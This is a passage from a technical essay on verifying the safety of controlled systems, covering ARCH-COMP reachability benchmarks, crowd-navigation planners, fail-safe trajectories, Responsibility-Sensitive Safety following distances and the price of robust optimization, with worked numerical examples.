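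Developers of reachability tools compare them on shared problems each year in ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" that doesn't rank the tools. Geretti (2025) reported on five tools for nonlinear systems, and a sixth joined in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) includes a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, analyzed over 20 time units. Each variable's starting value is uncertain by *W* in either direction. The table shows how wide the computed range of one variable was at the end.

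| Tool | Final width, *W* = 0.01 | Final width, *W* = 0.1 | Run time, *W* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.9 s |
| CORA | 0.004 | 0.060 | 248 s |
| Ariadne | 0.004 | 0.21 | 299 s |
| DynIbex | 0.01 | 2.07 | 1,820 s |

If all four tools work correctly, the true width for *W* = 0.1 is no more than about 0.031. The initial width was 0.2, so the real system brings paths closer together. DynIbex's range is more than 60 times too wide, even though it took the longest to compute. When *W* increased tenfold, JuliaReach's final width also grew about tenfold, but DynIbex's grew about 200-fold, which suggests that its errors were compounding. An engineer who had only DynIbex might wrongly conclude that the starting state was too uncertain for a useful guarantee.

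### Splitting and decomposition

A verifier can also split the starting set into pieces, as it did with the range of *k* in the drug example. According to *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), this can make interval methods much less conservative. But cutting every axis into ten parts produces 100 pieces in two dimensions and a million in six. The paper's method adaptively chooses where to split based on how strongly the system contracts errors.

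One ARCH-COMP benchmark models two coupled oscillators with four variables and an unknown coupling strength over 7 time units. CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and added two artificial surfaces at which the tool could shrink the computed reachable set. Geretti and colleagues write that without these surfaces, the set "would explode in size". They give CORA's run time as 571 seconds, although elsewhere they list it among the tools that could not finish. Ariadne would have needed too many splits to finish in a reasonable time. JuliaReach finished in 0.4 seconds using Taylor models.

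Decomposition divides the system itself into smaller parts. Geretti and colleagues describe a test model of a power grid with 14 nodes, 15 state variables and 27 algebraic equations that link them. The task is to prove that the grid returns to its initial region after a fault lasting 0.03 seconds. Only the tool CORA succeeded, taking 299 seconds to analyse 5 seconds of the grid's behaviour. Its developers split the grid into two subsystems, but only to bound the error of the linear approximation. Analysing the subsystems separately throughout would have lost information about how they affect each other and caused a large error. Another tool, DynIbex, got no further than half a second because of the number of variables. Power grids are among the domains that Ammann recommends for guaranteed safe AI, and real ones can have thousands of nodes.

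Engineers would gain much more from proving each component safe once and then combining the proofs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, develop a theory for doing this with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function resembles a measure of energy that falls whenever the system is away from its resting point, though a large enough input can push the energy up. Engineers prove a limit on each component's output, assuming a limit on its input. They can connect two components if the output limit of one ensures the input limit of the other. The amount of checking then depends mainly on the number of components and connections, instead of growing exponentially with the total number of variables.

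But connecting components uses up a safety margin, which Capucci and Myers call slack. Suppose each layer of connections can cancel up to 0.3 of the rate at which the energy falls. Three layers leave at least 0.1 of the original rate, so the combined proof still works. A fourth layer brings the possible total to 1.2, so the proof fails even though the real system may be stable. This is another source of conservatism, and it grows with the number of layers. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to future work, so they haven't yet shown how much slack large systems would have.

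### Controllers that pull errors together

Engineers can also change the system to make it easier to verify, as Omohundro recommends. Suppose that at each step a feedback controller shrinks every error to 0.9 of its previous size, and the verifier's calculation adds an error of 0.01. The total error from the calculation then never exceeds 0.1, however long the horizon.

The controller has to shrink errors faster than the verifier's shapes expand them. If it shrinks the rotating square to 0.9 times its width at each 45-degree step, the true square is 0.43 times its original width after a full turn. But a verifier that uses boxes multiplies the width by 0.9 × √2 = 1.27 at each step, so its box ends up 6.9 times as wide as the original even though the system is stable. To keep the box from growing, the controller would have to shrink errors to about 0.71 times their size or less at every step.

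Feedback helps in the ARCH-COMP driving benchmark, where a controller keeps a car close to a planned path. The model has ten variables, five for the car and five for the path. Three tools proved that the car would not collide with anything, taking between 32 and 573 seconds. JuliaReach was the fastest, but it treated each unknown disturbance as constant over time, so its guarantee does not cover the changing disturbances that the benchmark requires.

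### Invariants and barrier certificates

Some proofs don't need to follow the system step by step. An invariant is a property that stays true once it is true. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a chemical reaction with three concentrations, *x*, *y* and *z*, which change at these rates:

- *x*: −α*x* + β*yz*
- *y*: α*x* − β*yz* − γ*y*²
- *z*: γ*y*²

Four tools followed the reaction for 40 time units to bound the total concentration. This took between 25 and 6,432 seconds, depending on the tool and the constants, and the bounds were not quite exact. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, needed 0.2 seconds for an exact answer. The three rates add up to zero, so the total never changes. This argument holds for all values of the constants and at all times, but on its own it doesn't determine how the total is divided among the three concentrations.

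A barrier certificate is more flexible. In its simplest form, it is a function that is low at every starting state, high at every dangerous state, and never rises as the system moves. This proves that the system can never get from a starting state to a dangerous one, without calculating its path. PRoTECT, which joined the competition in 2026, found such certificates for the enzyme model in 4.4 seconds. They guarantee that one variable stays below a dangerous level for all time, while the tools in the table followed the system for only 20 time units.

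Finding the function can be very hard. PRoTECT searches for polynomials using sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This involves a matrix with 455 rows for a polynomial of degree 6 in 12 variables, and 23,426 rows for one of the same degree in 50 variables. PRoTECT produced results for only two of the seven nonlinear benchmarks. The others involved features it couldn't handle, such as cosines, switches between modes or requirements other than avoiding a dangerous region. Its other result, for the coupled oscillators, took 338 seconds, and the certificate was valid only to within a tolerance of 10^(−7) because of numerical instability.

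Researchers have tried different ways to make verification practical in high dimensions. *SCORE* (2026) notes that sum-of-squares methods and automated logic solvers scale poorly with the number of variables, and replaces their deterministic proof with a statistical one based on samples. This allows larger systems, but the certificate holds only with high confidence. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the deterministic approach. It observes that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains, and uses curvature information to get tighter ones. Each check takes slightly more computation, but the verifier has far fewer regions to search.

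### Neural networks as controllers

If a neural network controls the system, the verifier has to pass the reachable set through both the network and the system's equations at every control step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks of this kind. All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

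| System | State variables | Horizon | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s, 50 control steps | CORA succeeded in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s; JuliaReach could not prove it |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s, 20 control steps | CROWN-Reach succeeded in 67 s and JuliaReach in 825 s; CORA could not prove it |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s, 500 control steps | CORA succeeded in 227 s, after cutting each starting range to 40% |
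| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 control steps | No tool succeeded for the full starting set |

The number of variables is a poor predictor of difficulty here. Two tools verified the drone, which has 12 variables, but the spacecraft, which has four, is still unsolved. The cart also has four variables, but its controller acts 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps may make the tools more conservative.

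The choice of method matters a lot for the drone. Six of its variables can start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CROWN-Reach had to divide this starting set into 1,024 pieces, while CORA completed the proof about 100 times faster. JuliaReach succeeded only with ranges 100 times narrower, between −0.004 and 0.004. Covering the original set with pieces of that size would take 10^12 runs, or roughly 300,000 years if each took about ten seconds and they were run one after another.

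The spacecraft's equations are linear and its simulated paths look stable, yet CORA's reachable set explodes. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. The specification is nonlinear because calculating speed and distance from the state variables involves squares and square roots. But it can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's set grows before it is compared with the speed limit. JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of starting speeds in both directions, so the proof covers only a quarter of the original combinations of speeds.

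Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The designers trained one controller on individual states and another on whole sets of states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second.

A proof can also fail because the system violates its specification. Three of the tools found simulated flights in which the controller of a 12-variable airplane model did so, which means a more precise analysis could not have verified it. For a single pendulum, the result depended on how the controller's timing was modeled. Three tools verified a controller that updates its output at fixed intervals. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously and found a run that failed.

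Sasaki and colleagues used the same benchmarks and hardware as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) did in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. JuliaReach became considerably faster after its developers rewrote some of its libraries, and its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. But the four tools could verify essentially the same systems as the year before.

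## Robots in crowds and cars in traffic: when every path looks unsafe

A robot in a crowd has to allow for people turning or stopping at any time. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists.

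### Why the robot freezes

The planners that freeze predict each person's path as if the robot weren't there. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of a common method that assumes people walk at a constant velocity, apart from random accelerations. Without new measurements, the uncertainty about each person's position grows at every step of the prediction, until the regions where people might be cover all the free floor.

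Trautman shows that predicting people more accurately isn't enough to solve this problem. Even if a planner knows exactly where everyone will walk, a larger crowd's paths fill more of the floor. The robot's best remaining path then gets worse without limit, as measured by a combination of its length and penalties for collisions. A small group walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder can also cause trouble, because a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go around them all, even if they would let the robot through.

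People get through crowds by making room for each other, so Trautman built this into the predictions. His planner considers combinations of paths for the robot and the people around it. For every pair of people, or person and robot, at every moment, it multiplies the combination's probability by 1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* is a safety margin and α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99, this factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at distance *h* and 0.99 at 3*h*. Combinations in which everyone leaves room become the most likely, and the robot follows its path from the most likely combination. If someone doesn't give way as the robot approaches, the new measurements outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around.

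### Trials in a cafeteria

Trautman first tested the planners on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. Over ten runs, a planner with independent predictions took paths about 9% longer on average than the cooperative one. But the people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian whose place the robot took, so the test couldn't show whether people would make room for a robot.

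He then sent a real robot 6 m across a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, at no more than 0.3 m/s. If it came within a metre of a person or a wall and a collision seemed imminent, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs attempted | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent predictions, several possible goals per person | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Cooperation, one goal per person | 89 | 25 (28%) |
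| Cooperation, several possible goals per person | 108 | 21 (19%) |

The first planner used only the single most likely path for each person, so uncertainty about people's paths doesn't explain its failures. The robot often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but it couldn't steer precisely enough there. Excessive caution therefore made it less safe as well as less useful. The one-goal cooperative planner did much better, despite its cruder predictions of where each person was heading.

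Trautman designed the cooperative method, walked close behind the robot and decided himself when to stop it, so the results may be somewhat biased. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all these planners consistently failed. The best one made five runs in such crowds, and all five ended in an emergency stop.

The cooperative planner also has no safety guarantee. It gives a low probability to futures in which people ignore the robot, but a sound world model has to include those futures. The makers of a guaranteed safe AI would face the same choice about which human behaviours to include.

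*Frozone* (2020) is designed to reduce freezing without assuming cooperation. It predicts where pedestrians will close off the free space and steers the robot away early. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper describes freezing in denser crowds as hard to avoid completely without people's help. More recent work, including *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) and *CoCoNav* (2026), uses conformal methods, which use past prediction errors to choose a region that should contain the person with a set frequency, such as 95%. This region can be much smaller than a worst-case region, but people will sometimes step outside it.

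### Being able to stop in time

Suppose a pedestrian with a body radius of 0.3 m stands in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide and may walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction. After *t* seconds, the pedestrian could touch anything within 0.3 + 1.5*t* metres of the starting point. This area reaches both walls after about 1.1 seconds, so if the robot needs longer than that to get past, no verifier can prove that its path is free of collisions. Stopping the robot doesn't help, because the pedestrian could walk into it.

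This happens sooner in a crowd. At 0.55 people per square metre, each person has 1.8 square metres of floor. With the same body size and walking speed, each person's possible positions cover that much area within about 0.3 seconds.

Engineers can keep the robot moving by weakening the specification to "never moving at the moment of collision". A person may still bump into the robot, but the robot never runs into anyone, and the verifier only has to look ahead until the robot could have stopped.

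Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide drives along one wall of the corridor at 1 m/s. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.6 seconds to stop. The pedestrian can cover 0.9 m in that time, but the gap is always at least 1.1 m while the pedestrian stays in the middle. The robot can therefore pass at full speed, as long as the verifier repeats the check as the robot moves. If the pedestrian comes closer, the robot has to slow down, to at most 0.2 m/s at a gap of 0.3 m and to a complete stop at 0.15 m.

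A dense crowd can therefore still stop the robot. Trautman tested a planner that looked ahead only 0.5 seconds, roughly the robot's stopping time, and chose the fastest speed with a collision probability of no more than 0.3. Even with that generous limit, the robot could not get through crowds with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre and waited for them to thin out.

### Fail-safe trajectories

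Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, verified an automated car's plans while it was driving. A plan passed only if the space the car might occupy never overlapped the space other road users might occupy. They demonstrated the method in test drives. But for a long plan in busy traffic, the sets of possible positions can fill the road, just as they fill the corridor.

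A planner can avoid much of this problem by proving only that the car has a safe way out. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains how. The car starts with a fail-safe trajectory, a verified emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state such as a standstill. The planner then looks for a desirable next move that would leave the car with another verified emergency manoeuvre. If it finds one, the car makes the move; otherwise, it carries out the manoeuvre from the previous step. By induction, the car always has a safe way out, even though the planner never predicts traffic further ahead than the manoeuvre lasts.

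The car's intended trajectory can therefore be much less cautious than any trajectory the verifier could prove safe. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the intended trajectory only has to be drivable and obey the traffic rules, while the fail-safe trajectory also has to avoid every position other road users could reach in the worst case.

The harder the car brakes in an emergency, the shorter its planning horizon. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² takes 6.9 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s can walk 10.4 m in that time. At 8 m/s², the car stops in 1.7 seconds, and the pedestrian can walk only 2.6 m. A plan that relies on gentle braking therefore has to allow for many more people on the pavement. *Tackling Occlusions* uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Passengers may dislike braking this hard, but it should rarely happen.

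Pek notes that many online verification methods were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more, and many offered no alternative when a plan failed the check. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff verify each planned trajectory while the car is driving and provide for fail-safe operation.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* weakens the specification further, to "legal safety", which means the car must never cause an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. The guarantee does not cover what happens when someone runs a red light. Excluding illegal behaviour considerably shrinks the sets of positions that other road users could occupy, but some of that behaviour happens on the roads every day.

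### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, for systems other than cars. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a switch between them. Engineers work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. Before each control period, the switch checks whether the system would stay safe and end the period in a recoverable state whatever the advanced controller did. If so, the advanced controller may act; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

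The advanced controller could be a neural network of any size, because the check doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions. Short periods also leave prediction errors little time to grow before the next measurement. However, new measurements don't correct a mistaken assumption. If the brakes are weaker than modeled, every check may pass and the fallback controller may still fail to stop the car.

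The method needs a safe state that the fallback controller can reach. A robot in a corridor can stand still, but an aircraft in flight can't. Its fallback controller has to keep flying the aircraft until it lands, and the proof has to cover the whole descent. A car can stop, but stopping in a fast lane may be more dangerous than driving on.

Delayed harm is a more serious problem for AI. If an AI publishes instructions for making a pathogen, shutting the AI down afterwards doesn't withdraw them, and the damage may come months later. The verifier would have to predict the consequences of publication before allowing it, but the fallback controller was supposed to make such long-range prediction unnecessary. The safe mode that Dalrymple and colleagues propose works best for systems like power grids, where operators can detect a problem while there is still time to respond.

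### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a multi-lane road, other cars can surround a car so closely that its driver could not avoid a collision if they all swerved towards it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that forbidding such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot". The paper also rejects testing as the main evidence of safety, because showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the software.

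The three researchers, from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead. It turns the legal duty of reasonable care into mathematical rules, which a car must follow so that it never causes an accident. For a car behind another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds and then brakes at *b* or more. The front car brakes at no more than *B*.

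If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the rear car may travel 21 m and reach 22 m/s before it responds. It may then travel another 60.5 m while it brakes. The front car travels 25 m before it stops, so the minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The table shows how this distance changes with the assumptions, and how many cars 4.5 m long could pass in one lane at that spacing.

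| Assumptions | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,091 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m | 837 |
| Rear car may manage only 1 m/s², as on ice | 238 m | 297 |
| As in the first row, but with a response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1,865 |

If both cars do the worst that the assumptions allow, they stop just touching. The required distance is therefore the shortest safe one under those assumptions, and none of the caution comes from loose calculation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms that the RSS rules are safe and optimal along the direction of travel, with a machine-checked proof in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the chemical-reaction benchmark.

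The rules also avoid the exponential growth in computation that occurs in many reachability methods. The car calculates its maximum permitted acceleration for each other vehicle separately and obeys the lowest limit. This works because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, and the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together.

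### What "reasonable" assumptions give up

A car that hits a stationary lorry can decelerate at far more than 8 m/s². If that happens 56.5 m ahead of the rear car, and the rear car does the worst that its own assumptions allow, it hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The rear car followed the rules, but the model left out such sudden stops, which happen on real roads.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say openly that they use "sound" mainly to mean that an interpretation of the law agrees with how people interpret it, not that it covers everything another driver might do. They say that a larger *B* makes the model more sound but the driving more defensive, and they want regulators to choose the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that assuming a true worst case would make the car always keep the distance needed behind a vehicle with the best brakes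 on the road, such as a race car, which would be safe but not very useful.

Conditions also vary too much for one set of values to suit them all. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement and concludes that people are unlikely to want a car that always allows for the ice. In the table, such a car would stay 238 m behind the car ahead even in good weather. A car that measures the road surface could use the shorter distance when it is safe, but it might meet ice just after measuring dry road.

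RSS also depends on cooperation, much as Trautman's planner does. Its designers considered letting a car change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust, but rejected this rule as overcautious because the car would block traffic. RSS instead lets the car count on others to brake reasonably. Drivers' record of sharing the road, and the law behind it, make this assumption fairly reliable, but it can fail against an opponent, such as a driver who brakes as hard as possible to stage a crash for the insurance money.

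The guarantee is therefore about responsibility, which can itself be hard to assign. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can assign responsibility incorrectly when a vehicle departs from the prescribed response in a way that helps someone else.

### Following distances in real and simulated traffic

*Vision Zero* (2019) estimates that a version of RSS for assisting human drivers would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes, given the sensors of the time. The figure is a forecast by advocates of the method, not a count of crashes avoided. The paper also says that the rules should allow agile driving, because an overly defensive car would block traffic.

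The 56.5 m distance is 2.8 seconds at 20 m/s, close to what some drivers already keep. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded traffic with a three-second rule for following distance in Germany and found that drivers violated it by around 10% on average. But its worked example has a car moving at only about 3 m/s, so drivers may behave differently at higher speeds.

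In the simulations of *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing all human drivers with automated cars made the road more efficient, but the gains were limited until nearly every car was automated. The simulations used a time gap of 1.5 seconds, or 30 m at 20 m/s, which is shorter than the RSS minimum in every row of the table. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, a value from an example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the RSS minimum falls by 22.4 m to 34.1 m, close to the simulated gap. This reduction requires no new assumption about other drivers, and it is nearly as large as the reduction from assuming that the front car can't stop instantly.

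Delays increase the safe distance a car must keep. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. If the connection added 0.1 seconds to a one-second response time, the car would need to keep another 3.3 m of distance.

Other drivers may also take advantage of a cautious car. In the model in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026), human drivers cut in front of automated cars when the gap is 12 m, but want 23 m in front of other human drivers, who are less likely to give way. When half the cars are automated, the road's capacity falls from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour. It exceeds the original level only when more than 85% are automated. Real drivers may be less calculating than the model assumes.

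A gap of 56.5 m gives such drivers plenty of room to cut in. If one enters 12 m ahead of the automated car at the same speed, the one-lane RSS rule requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If the new car holds its speed, this takes about 1.7 seconds and slows the automated car from 20 to about 13 m/s, so the cars behind it have to slow down too.

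## Robust optimization: paying for protection against the worst case

A car's safe following distance depends on only a few uncertain quantities, so assuming the worst value of each adds a few dozen metres. A supply plan or a power grid may depend on thousands, so a planner who guards against the worst value of all of them at once may have to leave a lot of capacity unused, even if those values are extremely unlikely to occur together.

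Robust optimization, a branch of operations research, studies this problem. The planner describes the possible values of the uncertain numbers with an uncertainty set, then looks for the best decision that satisfies every constraint for every value in the set. This decision usually achieves less than a plan that treats the estimates as exact, and researchers call the loss the price of robustness. A smaller uncertainty set reduces the loss, but the planner has to justify leaving values out.

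### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a lorry carries 200 crates, each with a stated weight of 20 kg and a true weight within 2 kg of that. The stated weights total 4,000 kg, and the planner must decide how much spare capacity to reserve.

This is a linear constraint, in which a sum of amounts, each multiplied by a coefficient, must stay below a limit. The planner knows each coefficient only within an interval. Call the largest possible error in a coefficient, multiplied by the amount it applies to, that coefficient's exposure. Each crate has an exposure of 2 kg. Three well-known methods calculate the reserve from the exposures:

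- Full protection adds up all the exposures, which gives 400 kg.
- An ellipsoidal set takes the square root of the sum of the squared exposures and multiplies it by a safety factor Ω. This gives 28.3 × Ω kg.
- A budgeted set adds up only the Γ largest exposures, which gives 2 × Γ kg. If Γ is not a whole number, the planner adds the matching fraction of the next exposure.

Full protection goes back to Soyster's 1973 paper, *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. The uncertainty set is a box, and the plan must work at its worst corner, where every crate weighs 22 kg.

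An ellipsoid excludes the corners of the box, where many coefficients are extreme at once. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) showed that several important types of problem can still be solved efficiently with ellipsoidal sets, either exactly or approximately. But an ellipsoid turns a linear problem into a quadratic one, which is harder to solve if some decisions must be whole numbers.

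In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim avoided this difficulty with the budgeted set. In *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng describe planning with this set as a game in which the planner decides first and an adversary then raises costs within a budget of Γ. They note that if a computer can efficiently solve a problem of yes-or-no choices with known costs, it can also efficiently solve the version with a budgeted set. If the planner instead lists possible scenarios one by one, all but trivial problems of this kind become computationally hard.

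### How large a budget the planner needs

With a budget of Γ, the plan always works if no more than Γ coefficients differ from their estimates. If more of them differ, it still works with high probability, provided that the errors are independent and symmetric, meaning that errors of the same size in either direction are equally likely. The chance of breaking the constraint is then at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of uncertain coefficients.

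The crate example shows where this formula comes from. Each crate's error, written as a fraction of 2 kg, lies between −1 and 1. The lorry is overloaded only if these fractions add up to more than Γ. For any positive number θ, the chance of that is at most exp(−θΓ) times the average value of exp(θ × the sum). Because the errors are independent, this average is the product of *n* averages, one for each crate. Because the errors are symmetric and never exceed 1, each of those averages is at most exp(θ²/2). The chance of an overload is therefore at most exp(*n*θ²/2 − θΓ). Choosing θ = Γ/*n* minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

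For a 1% chance of overload, Γ has to be √(2*n* ln 100). With 200 crates, this is about 43, so the reserve falls from 400 kg to 86 kg. The ellipsoidal set gives the same reserve here because all the exposures are equal. With this set, the chance of overload is at most exp(−Ω²/2), according to the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), so the planner needs Ω = 3.03.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ for a 1% chance | Γ for a one-in-a-million chance |
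|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 (96%) | 10 (all) |
| 200 | 43 (21%) | 74 (37%) |
| 2,000 | 136 (7%) | 235 (12%) |
| 20,000 | 429 (2%) | 743 (4%) |

With ten crates, the planner needs a reserve for nearly all of them, but with 20,000, a reserve for 4% reduces the chance of overload to one in a million. When there are many uncertain quantities, the planner can reserve for a smaller share of them because independent errors mostly cancel out.

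The formula is somewhat conservative. If every crate is either 2 kg too heavy or 2 kg too light, with equal probability, a reserve of 86 kg fails only about 0.1% of the time. Bertsimas and Sim also give a more exact formula, which requires a budget of about 34 for a 1% chance of failure.

### What the protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The problem had 200 items, and each weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%. The violation bounds below come from the more exact formula.

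| Γ | Bound on the chance of exceeding the limit | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 45% | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 0.63% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.0018% | 2.43% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 3.29% |
| 200 (full protection) | 0 | 5.5% |

A budget of 36.8 avoids more than 70% of the loss from full protection, but even the full loss is only 5.5%, because the weights are nearly known. If each of the lorry's crates could be up to 20 kg heavier or lighter than stated, full protection would require a reserve of 4,000 kg, as much as the whole stated load, while a budget of 43 would require 860 kg.

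The price of robustness can also be misleading, because it compares the robust plan with a plan that may not work. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives the example of an antenna made of 40 rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring so that the antenna responds to signals from a narrow range of directions and ignores the rest. The response should be between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions, and the best design on paper keeps it to at most 0.018 in the unwanted ones. But when the amplification had random errors of up to 0.1%, the largest unwanted response in 100 simulated antennas ranged from 97 to 536.

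Protecting the design with an ellipsoidal set kept the unwanted response at about 0.065, and full protection kept it at about 0.110. Both are much higher than 0.018, which no real antenna would achieve. Both robust designs also worked almost perfectly with errors 20 times larger than their designers had allowed for.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found similar problems in NETLIB, a library of mostly real-world linear programs that developers use to test software. They treated coefficients with many decimal places, such as 8.598819, as measurements that could be slightly wrong. In 13 of 90 programs, random errors of 0.01% in these coefficients made the standard solution violate some constraint by more than 50% of its limit. Nemirovski (2012) adds in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100% in six of those programs and reached 210,000% in one, PILOT4.

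One constraint in PILOT4 shows how such small errors can cause large violations. It requires a total of at least 23.4. The standard solution meets it exactly, by subtracting about 104,935 from about 104,958. If the coefficients behind the subtracted number are all 0.1% too low, the true total is 105 lower, a drop of about 450% of the requirement. Even with independent random errors of up to 0.1%, the violation exceeds 150% of the requirement with a probability of 0.18. Standard optimization treats the coefficients as exact, so it doesn't penalize solutions that are this sensitive to errors.

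Even so, robust solutions that withstood errors of 0.1% never lost more than 1% of the objective, and full protection reduced it by about as much as ellipsoidal protection did. These problems had other solutions that were almost as good as the best one and much less fragile.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's most striking example is a framework of bars that holds up a load. Its compliance measures how much it gives way. The best design for the intended load has a compliance of 1.000 under that load, but a different load only 1% as strong can make the compliance 17 times higher. A robust design protects against every small load of up to 10% of the intended one, including the most damaging combination. In the worst case, its compliance is 1.003, compared with more than 3,360 for the original design. Under the intended load, its compliance is 1.002, which is 0.2% higher than the original's. This guarantee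 requires no assumption about how likely each load is.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI therefore can't assume that worst-case protection always sacrifices a lot of performance. The loss depends on how wide the intervals are and on whether robust alternatives exist. But most of these examples involve errors of 10% or less, and the makers of a world model for an advanced AI will often be far less certain.

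### When the errors move together

The drop from 400 kg to 86 kg depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that one faulty scale weighed every crate, with the same error each time, equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and +2 kg. Each crate's weight still lies within the same interval, and its error is still symmetric. But the reserve of 86 kg covers only 0.43 kg per crate, so the lorry is overloaded whenever the scale's error exceeds that, which happens 39% of the time. To reduce the chance to 1%, the planner needs a reserve of 392 kg, almost as much as full protection requires.

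The planner has to compare crates from the same load to find the problem. Checking each crate separately against its possible range wouldn't reveal it, because the range is the same in both cases.

A small error shared by all coefficients matters more as their number grows. Suppose the scale contributes up to 0.2 kg to each crate's error, and independent packing errors contribute up to 1.8 kg. For 200 crates, a reserve of 117 kg keeps the chance of a larger total error to 1%, with 40 kg for the scale and 77 kg for packing. For 20,000 crates, the planner needs 4,000 kg for the scale but only 773 kg for packing. The scale then accounts for 84% of the reserve, though it causes only a tenth of each crate's possible error. Calibrating it would reduce the reserve far more than improving the packing.

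Independent errors can also break the guarantee if they aren't symmetric. If customers understate weights by an average of 0.5 kg per crate, a load of 200 crates weighs on average 100 kg more than stated, and the 86 kg reserve is too small for most loads.

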